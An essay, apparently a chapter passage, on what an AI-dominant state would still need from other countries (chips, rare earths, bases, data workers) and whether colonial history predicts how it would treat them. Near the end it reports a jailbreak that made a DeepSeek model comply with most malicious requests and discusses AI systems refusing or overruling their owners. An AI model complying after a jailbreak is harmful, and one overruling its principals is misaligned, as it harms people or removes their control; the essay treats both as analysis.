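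Robots in rich countries have not always reduced demand for workers elsewhere. Erhan Artuc and colleagues found that between 1995 and 2015, industries in rich countries that adopted more robots bought more from poorer countries, because they produced more and needed more parts and materials. But Marius Faber found that American robots reduced employment in the areas of Mexico whose exports competed with them. The two findings are consistent if robots help foreign suppliers of parts and hurt foreign rivals. If AI also automated the making of the parts, it would remove the gain that Artuc and colleagues found.

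Rulers can replace local workers with foreign ones without waiting for robots. Before October 2023, more than 100,000 Palestinians from the West Bank worked in Israel and its settlements, many of them in construction. After the Hamas attack, Israel barred most of them and recruited tens of thousands of workers from India, Sri Lanka and other Asian countries. Construction slowed sharply, and contractors asked the government to let the Palestinians return. The government kept most of them out because the ministers who made the decision were not responsible for completing the buildings.

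## What an AI-dominant power would still need from foreigners

Israel brought in workers from India and Sri Lanka to replace the Palestinian builders it kept out, so it needed fewer of the people it ruled but still needed foreigners. A country that replaced all such workers with robots would still need chips and motors for the robots, and many of those parts come from abroad.

An *AI-dominant power* is a state, alone or together with its companies, whose lead in AI gives it decisive economic and military superiority. Its *residual dependence* is what it would still need from people or states abroad. No state has such a lead yet. The United States comes closest, with China second, so most examples here concern American needs.

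| Need | Main suppliers in 2026 | Time to replace them | What advanced AI and robots would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and chipmaking machines | Taiwan, South Korea, Netherlands, Japan | Ten years or more | Faster design and construction, but robots need chips too |
| Energy and data-centre sites | Mostly the power itself, plus Gulf and Asian hosts | One to five years | Faster construction |
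| Skilled people | China, India, Taiwan, Europe | Ten to twenty years to train others | Much less need, first for researchers |
| Customers | Europe and Asia | Nobody can replace them quickly | Less need for what their money buys |
| Bases and airspace | About 80 countries | Months to years | Some less need |
| Help against rivals and dangerous uses of AI | Chipmaking countries, and any state with a data centre | No full replacement | Better detection, though not arrests |
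| Acceptance as a leader | Other governments and peoples | No replacement | Less need, if force becomes cheap |
| Minerals and refining | China, Indonesia, Congo | Five to fifteen years | Faster plant design and construction |

The times are rough estimates drawn from the cases below.

### Chips and the machines that make them

American companies design most of the world's AI chips but make few of them. *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra 2026) reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory that AI chips use.

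TSMC's factories in Arizona show how long it takes to move production. The company announced the first one in 2020. According to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen 2026), that factory had begun to earn a profit by July 2026 but was still increasing its output. TSMC planned to start equipping the second factory at the end of 2026 and the third in September 2027. It has also raised its American commitment from $165 billion to $265 billion and now plans twelve factories (Chen, *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push*, 2026). On 5 December the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN, in *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片* (2026), relayed a New York Times report that American technology companies still rely heavily on Taiwan for advanced chips. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, expects Taiwan to keep making most of them for the foreseeable future, because the suppliers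 and skilled workers are there.

Moving production is also easier than replacing the foreign company that does it. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, owns the Arizona factories, equips them with Dutch machines, and brought about half of its first 2,200 workers there from Taiwan. The factories would protect the United States against a blockade of Taiwan, and TSMC could hardly move them back in a dispute, but it could stop sending engineers and new designs.

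Intel is the closest American alternative to TSMC. TechInsights' *EUV's Geopolitical Horizons* reports that Intel now uses ASML's newest machines in volume production. This makes TSMC easier to replace than ASML. China has had a strong reason to copy ASML's machines since 2019, when the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld a licence to export one. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype, which had yet to make a working chip.

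AI can already help design chips and tune the processes that make them, and robots could put up factories faster. But an ASML machine has more than 100,000 parts from many specialised suppliers, and a newcomer would have to learn to make most of them to the same precision. AI might cut the time needed to build a replacement from ten years to five, or to less if it were much better than today's, but the power would depend on foreign suppliers in the meantime.

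### Sites, skills and customers

Most of the largest AI data centres are in the United States. American companies build abroad mainly where they can get electricity and permits sooner. In May 2025, for example, the American and Emirati governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. Several countries compete for such projects, so none can ask for much.

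The hosts of data centres are also in a weaker position than the hosts of mines. The economist Raymond Vernon observed that a host government gained bargaining power once a foreign company had invested in a mine, because the company could not take the mine away. He called this the obsolescing bargain. A data centre's chips go out of date within several years, so the host soon needs new ones from the foreign power. Fuel gives some countries more bargaining power. Three countries mine almost three quarters of the world's uranium, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026*.

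Foreigners supply much of the skill behind American AI. The think tank MacroPolo found that, of the top fifth of AI researchers working in American institutions in 2022, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. Most of these people bargain for themselves over salaries and visas, and their home countries gain little from it. But a government can sometimes withhold skilled people. In October 2025, for example, China restricted its rare-earth experts from working on foreign projects.

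In September 2025, American immigration officers detained more than 300 South Koreans who were helping to build a battery factory in Georgia. Trump asked whether they might stay to train Americans, but nearly all went home. The United States then agreed that such workers could use short-term business visas. Its need for their skills had briefly given South Korea's government an advantage. AI is likely to reduce the need for researchers before it reduces the need for people who can install an unfamiliar machine.

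AI companies need revenue from customers to pay for their computers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about half of its 2024 revenue outside the United States. A country with a large market can also force a company to obey its laws. Brazil's supreme court blocked the social network X in August 2024 because X had defied court orders, and within about six weeks X paid its fines and appointed a legal representative. China used its buying power in 2025 when it halted purchases of American soybeans, then offered to resume them as part of a trade deal.

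This leverage could shrink as AI improves. A country sells abroad to buy things it can't make as cheaply at home. If machines at home could make nearly everything, foreign money would be useful mainly for buying minerals, land and a few scarce products. A customer country with none of these would have little to offer.

### Bases, policing and acceptance

The United States had roughly 750 military bases in about 80 countries in 2021, by the anthropologist David Vine's count. Host governments have sometimes bargained well. In 2009, after Russia offered it $2 billion in loans and aid, Kyrgyzstan raised the annual rent on an air base that supplied American forces in Afghanistan from $17.4 million to $60 million.

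Turkey was less successful in 2003. The United States offered it billions of dollars to let the 4th Infantry Division invade Iraq from the north, and the Turkish parliament narrowly refused. The division went by sea to Kuwait instead, and Baghdad fell without it. The bases had been worth less to the Americans than many Turks had assumed. Satellites can pass over a country without its permission, and in June 2025 American bombers flew from Missouri to Iran and back. But they refuelled from tanker aircraft, which still need airfields. Drones can stay up longer than crewed aircraft, but they also need fuel.

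An AI-dominant power would also want other states to help keep advanced chips from its rivals. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced that companies would need licences to export advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani 2026). Data-centre operators also need licences to sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients. The department can enforce much of this alone, because it can refuse a buyer the next shipment. It had less power over chipmaking machines, so in 2023 it had to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict their own companies' sales.

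Stopping dangerous uses of AI, such as help in making a biological weapon, may require cooperation from any country with a laboratory and a computer. Better surveillance could find the laboratory, but somebody would still have to enter it, and the local police are usually the easiest people to send. This gives even poor states something to bargain with. In 1994, the United States promised North Korea two nuclear reactors and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year in return for freezing its plutonium programme. But a power that could destroy a dangerous laboratory from the air at little risk would have less reason to make such a deal.

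A power that is accepted as a legitimate leader gets other kinds of help more easily, because willing allies need less payment and less watching. This acceptance would matter less to a power whose machines could easily compel obedience. Its leaders might still want acceptance for its own sake, and other governments can supply some forms of recognition while giving up almost nothing. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, broke with protocol to meet Trump at the airport, which Trump called "a big win". AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that Trump had few concrete gains to show from this or the year's two earlier summits.

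### Minerals and refining

Many countries have useful ores, but few refine them. According to the IEA, the largest refining country for each important energy mineral, excluding rare earths, had an average share of 72 percent in 2025, up from 70 percent in 2023. The largest refiner was Indonesia for nickel and China for the other main minerals.

A refinery outside the country that dominates refining costs 20 to 150 percent more to build and about 50 percent more to run. It must also buy unusual equipment and adjust its process until customers certify the product. For one important step in making powerful magnets, the IEA found only one equipment supplier outside China, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones.

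Japan's experience gives a better idea of the time needed. China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, and from 2011 Japan invested in mines and refineries elsewhere, including $250 million in the Australian company Lynas. In May 2025 Lynas became the first company outside China to produce commercial quantities of dysprosium oxide, a rare-earth compound used in heat-resistant magnets. That took fourteen years at peacetime levels of spending.

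AI could help find ore, design refineries and discover materials that need fewer scarce metals. Robots could build and run the plants, but robots themselves contain rare-earth magnets. In April 2025 Elon Musk said that China's export controls were delaying production of Optimus, Tesla's human-shaped robot. A power that conquered a mine, even with robot guards, would still need a refinery to process the ore.

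### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are seventeen metals, most of which are fairly common in the ground. Some of them are used to make very strong magnets for cars, wind turbines, missiles and drones. China mines about 60 percent of the rare earths used in magnets, refines more than 90 percent and makes almost 95 percent of the magnets, according to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*. Two decades ago it made about half of the magnets.

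On 2 April 2025 Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world. Two days later China began requiring licences to export seven of the heavier rare earths and the magnets that contain them. The rule applied to buyers in every country. Some manufacturers had only a week's stock of magnets. Suzuki stopped making one car model, and Indian carmakers cut production. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that China stopped its rare-earth exports entirely in mid-May, after new American guidance on chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. A truce then restarted some of the trade.

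The second round began on 29 September, when the United States extended its export restrictions on blacklisted companies to their subsidiaries. China replied on 9 October with much wider controls, which would have required foreign companies to get Chinese approval to export a magnet if Chinese heavy rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of its value. China would have refused most military buyers outright. The IEA estimates that the full rules would have put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff, and on 30 October he and Xi made a deal near Busan, South Korea.

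The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms. The United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and postponed both the subsidiaries rule and new port fees on Chinese ships for a year. China suspended its October controls for a year, promised general licences for rare earths, and agreed to stop shipping certain chemicals used to make fentanyl and to buy 25 million tons of American soybeans annually for three years. The White House described the general licences as the de facto removal of controls that China had imposed since 2023.

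China's controls therefore won a tariff cut and a one-year delay of a rule that was only a month old. The German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* describes this as a return to an understanding the two sides had reached six weeks earlier, and predicts Beijing will conclude that escalation worked.

China then kept much of its leverage by delivering selectively. In the six months after the deal, it exported 33.2 million kilograms of rare-earth magnets, more than in the same months of any of the previous four years, as Evenett found in *Divide and Rule?* (2026). But the United States received 9 percent less than its average for those years, while Japan received 50 percent more. The United States received no yttrium metal, though it did get some yttrium compounds, which Evenett did not count. Yttrium protects jet engine blades from heat. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*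 puts yttrium shipments to the United States at 20 tons in February 2026, compared with over 66 tons in January 2025.

Later figures were no better for the United States. Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026) reported in July that magnet deliveries were 20 percent below their 2022–2024 average. In November, American imports of rare earths were nearly 75 percent below their level before the controls, according to a CSIS analysis summarised in Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026). The two figures probably differ because most American imports come as finished magnets, which the second figure seems to leave out.

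Sources disagree about Japan. In January, the US government's USCC *China Bulletin* (2026) reported that China was using export controls to try to coerce Japan, and the November CSIS analysis lists Japan among the countries hit hardest. Evenett found no sign in the trade data up to April that China had cut off Japanese buyers, though the totals could hide refusals to sell to particular companies, such as arms makers.

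On 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension of its October 2025 rare earth controls by only two months, to 10 January (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that China had learned not to keep its side of a promise all at once. Short extensions let it reopen the bargain whenever the United States does something it dislikes. But China's leverage did not prevent the new American chip rule, which took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

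### How long the leverage lasts

The earlier illustration treated the cost of replacing people as a single sum, but with minerals, the time needed to build a replacement supply matters more than the money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing a supply would cost a country 100 a year, and that it could build its own in five years for a total of 60. The 60 would be worth spending, but a cut-off today would still cost the country 500 before the new supply was ready. If AI and robots halved the building time, the loss would fall to 250. Adding a stockpile that lasted a year and a half would cut it to 100.

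The IEA estimates that diversifying the supply of rare earths for magnets would cost about $60 billion over ten years, less than 1 percent of the value of the production at risk in a single year. Even tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1 percent to the cost of a car. So the United States and its allies can easily afford to diversify their supply, but they can't do it quickly.

China's controls have made them hurry. CSIS counts more than $7.3 billion in American government commitments to the industry, including a guaranteed minimum price for the main American producer. Rare earths were the only group of minerals in the IEA's study whose refining became less concentrated. But the United States produced only about a third of the rare-earth compounds and metals it used in 2025. *Billions in US-funded rare earths are Asia-bound* (Jamasmie 2026) reports that companies with American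 backing sell much of their output to Japan and South Korea because the United States has too few magnet factories.

*The Burn and the Choke* (Camba 2026) argues that American controls on chips will outlast China's leverage over rare earths. This seems likely, since a rare-earth refinery is easier to copy than an ASML lithography machine. Either side can lose its advantage by using it, because each threat gives the other side a stronger reason to build a substitute.

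### Who holds the leverage

In 1945 the Indian army had some 2.5 million men, and doubts about its loyalty soon helped end British rule. ASML has about 44,000 employees and TSMC more than 80,000. The two companies could stop the world's production of advanced chips, but their managers and governments decide whether to withhold a machine or a shipment. Ordinary Dutch and Taiwanese citizens have some influence over this leverage through elections, while Chinese citizens have almost none over their country's leverage in rare earths.

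Even these governments are less free to withhold supplies than their market shares suggest. Taiwan depends on American arms against China, so it can hardly refuse chips to the United States. ASML's machines contain American parts, including the light source, which gives Washington a say in where ASML sells them. China has fewer such ties, which helps explain why it could openly use rare earths against the United States.

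Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, a battery metal, and has used it as leverage. It limited exports in 2025, and the price rose by about 130 percent between January 2025 and April 2026, according to the IEA. The government gained revenue and more attention from Washington. Congolese who dig cobalt by hand had no say in the quota, and some lost buyers for their ore. Battery makers can switch to designs without cobalt, and many already have.

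Most countries supply nothing whose loss would do a dominant power much harm. Some can offer a military base or a vote at the United Nations, and others a modest market. Colonial rulers needed tax collectors and labourers in nearly every district they governed, which gave millions of people a little leverage each. A need for lithography machines gives leverage only to the countries that make them.

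### Intermediaries and data workers

AI companies still work through local people, and the historian Quinn Slobodian thinks the companies' critics give these people too little attention. In *Digital Bandung*, published in The Ideas Letter, he objects to a wave of books that describe technology companies as empires plundering helpless users. He argues that real empires delegated and relied on a comprador class. Compradors were originally local merchants who handled European companies' business in Asia. Colonialism was an unequal exchange, but local middlemen also gained from it, and today's users likewise get real pleasure from their phones. Slobodian also notes that more than half of Americans own shares in technology companies, directly or through pensions, so many users profit from the companies they complain about.

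The essay does not name anyone who plays the comprador's role in AI. G42, an Emirati technology company, is a good candidate. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it, after G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. G42 could ask for a lot because it had money, electricity and the option of staying with Chinese suppliers. In Robinson's terms, it also needed less from its own society than most collaborators, since the Emirates' rulers backed it.

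Sama, an American outsourcing company with an office in Nairobi, had much less bargaining power. It hired Kenyans to label descriptions of violence and abuse so that OpenAI could train its chatbot to avoid them. TIME reported in 2023 that they took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Other Kenyans removed violent posts from Facebook for Sama, and many of them say the work gave them lasting trauma.

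These workers have gained more recognition than money. In May 2023 about 150 of them voted in Nairobi to form a union. About 185 former moderators sued Facebook's owner, Meta, over their dismissal, and in September 2024 a Kenyan appeal court ruled that they could sue it in Kenya. But companies can move data work as easily as call-centre work. In March 2024 Scale AI, an American supplier of training data, closed its Remotasks platform to Kenyans with little warning.

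AI models now check much of the data that people used to label, and companies pay more for the judgement of doctors, lawyers and programmers. These specialists earn far more than the Kenyans did, but they work alone, often on short contracts, and many are training the models that may replace them.

Intermediaries who control something physical or legal are likely to last longer. A foreign company can reach customers without a local partner, since anyone with a phone can use a chatbot in their own language, but it needs one to obtain a licence, a grid connection or a government's health records.

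### What other states can do

Other states can try to depend less on the dominant power or make it depend more on them. Europe's main plan takes the first approach. According to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026), Europe plans seven very large computing centres, called gigafactories, for about €30 billion. They would let Europeans train models and store data without an American cloud company, but they would still need American-designed chips made in Taiwan. Closing them would not hurt Americans, so they will give Europe far less leverage than ASML does.

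Models with open weights also reduce dependence, because anyone can download one and run it on their own computers, where its maker cannot switch it off. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The best open models are Chinese and some months behind the best American ones. A country that uses them for its schools and tax office would lose little if the Americans cut off access to theirs. But being a few months behind could matter a great deal in a war or a race to improve AI, and a country that downloads a model gains nothing it could withhold from others.

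Refining can do both. Latin America refines only about a fifth of its main energy minerals apart from lithium, and the IEA calculates that processing more at home could raise the value of its output by nearly half. It would then sell something harder to replace than ore. Japan's years of investment gave it other sources of rare earths and, together with its advanced magnet industry, made it a partner the United States wants.

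Governments can also give up such leverage. Malaysia had recently become the first country outside China to produce dysprosium oxide when it promised the United States, in an October 2025 trade agreement, not to ban or limit rare earth exports. In return, it got lower tariffs on some goods and a better chance of American investment. A small country that trades mostly with larger ones may reasonably prefer these benefits to a threat it would never dare to carry out.

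Such countries would have a stronger position if they acted together. Slobodian proposes a "Silicon Bandung", after the 1955 conference in Indonesia where 29 Asian and African states met without the great powers. Its members might share computing centres, agree on rules for foreign AI companies, or sell a mineral only as a group. Like the tax clerks in the earlier illustration, they would find it hard to stay united, because a dominant power can offer any one of them better terms for leaving. China has already shown how this works with rare earths. European companies received record deliveries of several of them while American companies went short, and Evenett warns that the European companies could lose this supply if the European Union restricted Chinese imports.

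## Is the colonial record too hopeful a guide?

Most countries may soon have little that an AI-dominant power needs. Colonial history is the obvious place to look for how such a power might treat them, and it offers some comfort. Where Europeans did not settle in large numbers, most subject peoples survived, some won rights, and nearly all saw foreign rule end. This was partly because the rulers needed local people, though values, rival powers and the expense of ruling also contributed.

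But rulers' need for local people never guaranteed those people decent treatment. King Leopold II of Belgium, who ruled the Congo Free State as his own possession from 1885 to 1908, needed Africans to collect wild rubber. His agents held women hostage until the men brought in their quotas, and soldiers shot people in villages that fell short. Most historians think the population fell by millions, through disease and hunger as well as killing, though nobody took a proper census. Leopold could easily force the collectors to work, so they had almost no leverage. He gave up the colony to the Belgian state only after campaigners in Britain and the United States had turned its abuses into a scandal.

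People under an AI-dominant power could fare badly even if they fared no worse than colonised peoples did, and they might fare worse.

### Forecasting when conditions have changed

Counting how often something happened in similar past cases gives a misleading forecast if the new case lacks something that produced the old results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that empires ruled 100 peoples and needed the work of 80 of them. Sixty of those 80 kept most of their land and population, but only 5 of the other 20 did. Counting all 100 puts a people's chance of doing so at 65 percent. For a people whose work nobody needs, the better estimate is 25 percent, though it rests on only 20 cases.

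Empires needed local people in most cases. In the few exceptions, such as the Australian grasslands and the Chagos Islands, somebody wanted the land. Empires seldom conquered people who had neither useful labour nor useful land, so historians of empire have little reason to write about them. Judging by the exceptions alone would therefore lead to too much pessimism about people whom nobody has a reason to disturb.

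Counting cases cannot show why rulers held back, and a forecast of how rulers would act under new conditions depends on knowing why. AI researchers have worked out one explanation in some detail, but it concerns governments and their own citizens, not empires and their colonial subjects.

### When a state stops needing its citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states respond to their citizens partly because citizens vote and protest, and partly because the state needs them to work, pay taxes, and staff its army, police and courts. They suspect that being needed matters more than voting. If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself with taxes on AI companies and would lose little by neglecting its people. Elections might continue, and crime might even fall, while voters' wishes counted for less and less. No one would have to plan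 this, because each state would adopt AI to keep up with its rivals.

Arendt pointed out that even the worst governments of the past needed people to carry out their orders, a limit that an AI-run state would not have.

Their main real-world comparison is with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil sales instead of taxing their people. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make the same comparison. Neither paper measures the effect of oil on government, but political scientists have tried to. In 2001 Michael Ross found that oil exporters were markedly less democratic, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 and found no sign that growing oil income made countries more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments in developing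 countries took control of their oil from foreign companies. This explanation is reasonable and fits the argument about AI, which depends on whether money reaches the government without passing through its citizens. But the evidence is too disputed to support a confident forecast.

Oil states also treat their citizens better than the argument might suggest. In early 2011, as revolts spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and wages. His government did not depend on its citizens' taxes, but it needed to prevent a revolt. A state with automated police would have less to fear from one, so oil states may also be too hopeful a comparison. But Norway has remained one of the world's most democratic countries since it found oil in 1969. It already had strong parties, courts and unions by then, which suggests that rights are safer if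 people secure them before the state stops needing their work.

### Why foreigners could lose more

In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, AI would remove the influence citizens have because they are needed, but leave them a weakened vote. People under foreign domination never had a vote to protect, so most of their influence came from being needed.

The Gulf states depend on foreign labor, but they can replace the workers. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work, but they get few of the benefits citizens enjoy. Kuwait had about 400,000 Palestinian residents in 1990, many of them teachers, engineers and officials who had lived there for decades. After Palestinian leaders sided with Iraq in the Gulf War, Kuwait expelled or shut out most of them and hired other foreigners.

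Citizens of the ruling country have sometimes protected foreigners, as British members of parliament did after the killings at the Hola camp in Kenya. If AI makes those citizens less important to their own government, their sympathy will do less for anyone abroad. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about domestic politics, but if its argument is right, foreigners would lose their own leverage and some of their advocates at the same time.

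People who still have their own government are better off in one respect, because that government may need their taxes and obedience even if the foreign power needs nothing from them. A foreign power can end that need by supplying the government with AI. Robinson's collaborators had to keep a bargain with their own society as well as with the Europeans, since a king without followers was useless to the Europeans. A president with imported surveillance and robot guards could neglect his people much more safely. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says that Chinese exports of surveillance technology have already helped autocrats elsewhere suppress dissent.

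### How far ahead one country could get

All this assumes that one country can become dominant. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can do research to produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. They also give a toy model of how a small lead could become a very large one.

In ordinary exponential growth, an economy has size e^t at time t. A leader one unit of time ahead has size e^(t+1), so it is always e, or about 2.7, times as large as its follower. If growth itself speeds up, so that the size is e^(t²), the leader is larger by a factor of

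e^((t+1)²) ÷ e^(t²) = e^(2t+1)

| Time t | Leader's size relative to its follower, steady growth | Leader's size relative to its follower, accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 20 times |
| 2 | 2.7 times | 148 times |

The follower grows along exactly the same path and still ends up far behind. The model assumes that the follower never shortens its time lag, for example by copying. So far followers have copied quickly. Anthropic estimates that the best American models are at least several months, not years, ahead of the best Chinese ones.

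MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a country far enough ahead could become the de facto government of the world, possibly without fighting. It could buy up scarce minerals and power sites, or be the first to use resources in space, and so dominate other countries without making them poorer than before.

A government served by AI might also never end. Colonial governors eventually ran out of people willing to work for them on terms the empire could accept, but this government could store a copy of a loyal system and keep making new workers from it. This may be the biggest reason to distrust the colonial record as a guide, because even badly treated peoples could hope to outlast an empire.

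The historian Yuval Noah Harari foresees a new age of empire. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* summarises his book *Nexus* as arguing that railways and steamships gave a few countries the power to rule the world, and that control of data could do the same. He calls this data colonialism. In a talk reported by the Indian newspaper Udayavani, he imagined China or the United States holding the personal records of another country's politicians, journalists, judges and military leaders, which would make that country a colony without any foreign soldiers arriving.

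Harari told the IMF (2024) that the world risked repeating the Industrial Revolution "on steroids", because so few countries lead in AI. But a repetition would be the milder outcome, because industrial Britain needed Indian soldiers, clerks and cotton growers. People supply data simply by using their phones, and few countries have data that an AI company could not do without. The compromised politicians Harari describes are still collaborators in Robinson's sense, but a foreign power that can blackmail them has less need to reward them. Harari does not treat any of this as inevitable, and says in The Week's *India can't afford to leave AI to Chinese or Americans* (2025) that AI could either increase or reduce inequality.

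### Would such a power want to rule anyone?

Empires governed people partly to make them work. A power with robots might see no point in governing foreigners. It could buy or mine what it wanted and leave them alone. In Esteban and colleagues' model of mass killing, a victor also has little reason to kill foreigners who have no claim on its budget.

This is a good reason not to expect a new British India, but it leaves out the falling cost of ruling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governing a country costs 90 and brings in 100 from its people's work and 10 from its minerals and location. The ruler gains 20. If machines make the people's work worthless to him, he spends 90 to get 10 and should leave. If machines also cut the cost of governing to 5, he gains 5 by staying. When ruling costs so little, a mine, a base or fear of a hidden weapons laboratory may be reason enough to rule a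 country.

Neglect therefore seems more likely than exploitation for most peoples, and displacement more likely for those who live on something valuable. Either would be better than Leopold's Congo. But neglect can do harm where a country's workers have lost their foreign customers to machines, and a power can also harm people it has no interest in. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI industries could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight reaching Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees. That is an extreme case, but it would harm people who had no say in it.

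### Would wealth make it generous?

MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that great wealth will encourage cooperation, since a modest share of an enormous economy is worth more than a large share of today's. Amodei suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI might allow growth of 10 to 20 percent a year. At 15 percent, an economy would be about sixteen times as large after twenty years, so a government that gave away the same small share of national income would give about sixteen times as much.

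The history of foreign aid is mixed. According to the World Bank, Arab donors, mainly the Gulf oil states, gave 1.5 percent of their combined national income between 1973 and 2008, about five times the share given by the rich Western donors. Much of it went to other Arab countries. The Western donors gave about 0.5 percent in the early 1960s and 0.33 percent in 2024, although they had become several times richer. In 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency. Wealth seems to have increased the amount countries gave, but not the share of income they were willing to give. Recipients could do little when a donor stopped.

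MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that rising incomes make war less likely and democracy more likely. But most of those incomes came from people's work, so the same caution applies as with the colonial record. They also admit that the gains from AI could stay with a few people.

Irwin and colleagues propose a *token tax* to share the gains without relying on generosity. Each government would charge a percentage on AI services used in its country, so countries without data centres would also collect money. They acknowledge that the leading AI countries might veto such a tax. A country that could not do without foreign AI would have trouble insisting on one.

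### Would norms hold?

In 1900 a strong state could lawfully conquer a weak one. The UN General Assembly declared in 1960, by 89 votes to none, that all peoples have a right to self-determination, though Britain, France, the United States and six other countries abstained. In GZERO Media's *Why the world isn't fair*, Harari calls the ban on annexing a weaker neighbour the most fundamental rule of the global order, and says a Russian victory in Ukraine would end that order.

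The Chagos Islands show that norms can have some effect even where nobody needs the people concerned. In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised Britain to give up the islands, and the General Assembly backed the court by 116 votes to 6. In May 2025, half a century after it expelled the islanders, Britain signed a treaty to hand the islands to Mauritius. But the treaty gave Britain a 99-year lease on Diego Garcia, the island with the American base, and provided for resettlement only on the other islands.

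Ukraine is a less reassuring case. In October 2022, 143 states condemned Russia's annexation of four Ukrainian regions. Ukrainian soldiers and Western weapons have since done far more than that vote to limit Russia's gains. Nobody could supply such help against a power with decisive military superiority. The norm against annexation also does less to prevent informal control, which an AI-dominant power might prefer anyway.

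### Could weaker peoples have AI too?

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes how China, short of advanced chips, has focused on spreading cheap open-weight models that are nearly as good as the best. These models could run schools and tax offices, and could also help a small country check a mining contract or document abuses.

Downloaded models are less useful for defence. Amodei argues that only comparably powerful AI could stop a leader's drones and cyberattacks, and that a lead may grow because each generation of AI helps to build the next. A country also needs chips to run a downloaded model at scale. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia. If China is that short of computing power, most countries will depend on renting it. Anthropic adds that Chinese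 laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves.

Ethiopia's army in 1896 had enough modern rifles to beat the Italians. No war has tested whether a few months' lag in AI would matter as little as the difference between two models of rifle or would decide the outcome.

### Might the machines refuse?

Soldiers seldom refused to fire on colonial crowds. The riflemen at Amritsar obeyed, though two platoons refused at Peshawar in 1930. An AI system trained to refuse such orders could be more dependable, since every copy would refuse. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters and instructs it not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

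But whoever trains an AI model decides what it refuses. According to an Anthropic policy paper, American government testers used a common jailbreaking technique to get a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to comply with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. A government can also change suppliers, so a military that wants obedient AI will probably get it from someone. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

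Letting AI systems refuse orders is also dangerous, because a system that overrules its owners for good reasons might do so for bad ones too. AI developers are therefore wary of giving machines much discretion.

### A lead for democracies

If somebody is going to dominate, it may matter who. Amodei wants democracies to reach that position first. He too argues that AI would free dictators from relying on people, whose cruelty has limits, and that a country far ahead of the others could overpower them. He therefore opposes selling advanced chips to China, and he thinks a coalition of democracies could contain autocracies. In its paper, Anthropic aims for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, so that democracies would set the rules and could negotiate with China about safety from strength.

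Amodei ranks democracies with strong AI second among the dangers, after the Chinese Communist Party, because AI tools need so few operators that a government could use them to get around the usual safeguards. He also lists AI companies as a danger. He argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

His firmest limits, on mass surveillance and mass propaganda, apply to a government's treatment of its own people. To protect foreigners, he proposes an international taboo, which a dominant democracy would have to enforce against itself. He also suggests treating the worst uses of AI, including some offensive uses of autonomous weapons, as crimes against humanity.

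The Decoder reports that some critics accuse Anthropic of spreading fear to limit competition. Others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, which helps the American immigration agency track migrants. These criticisms are about Anthropic's motives, and its claims could still be right.

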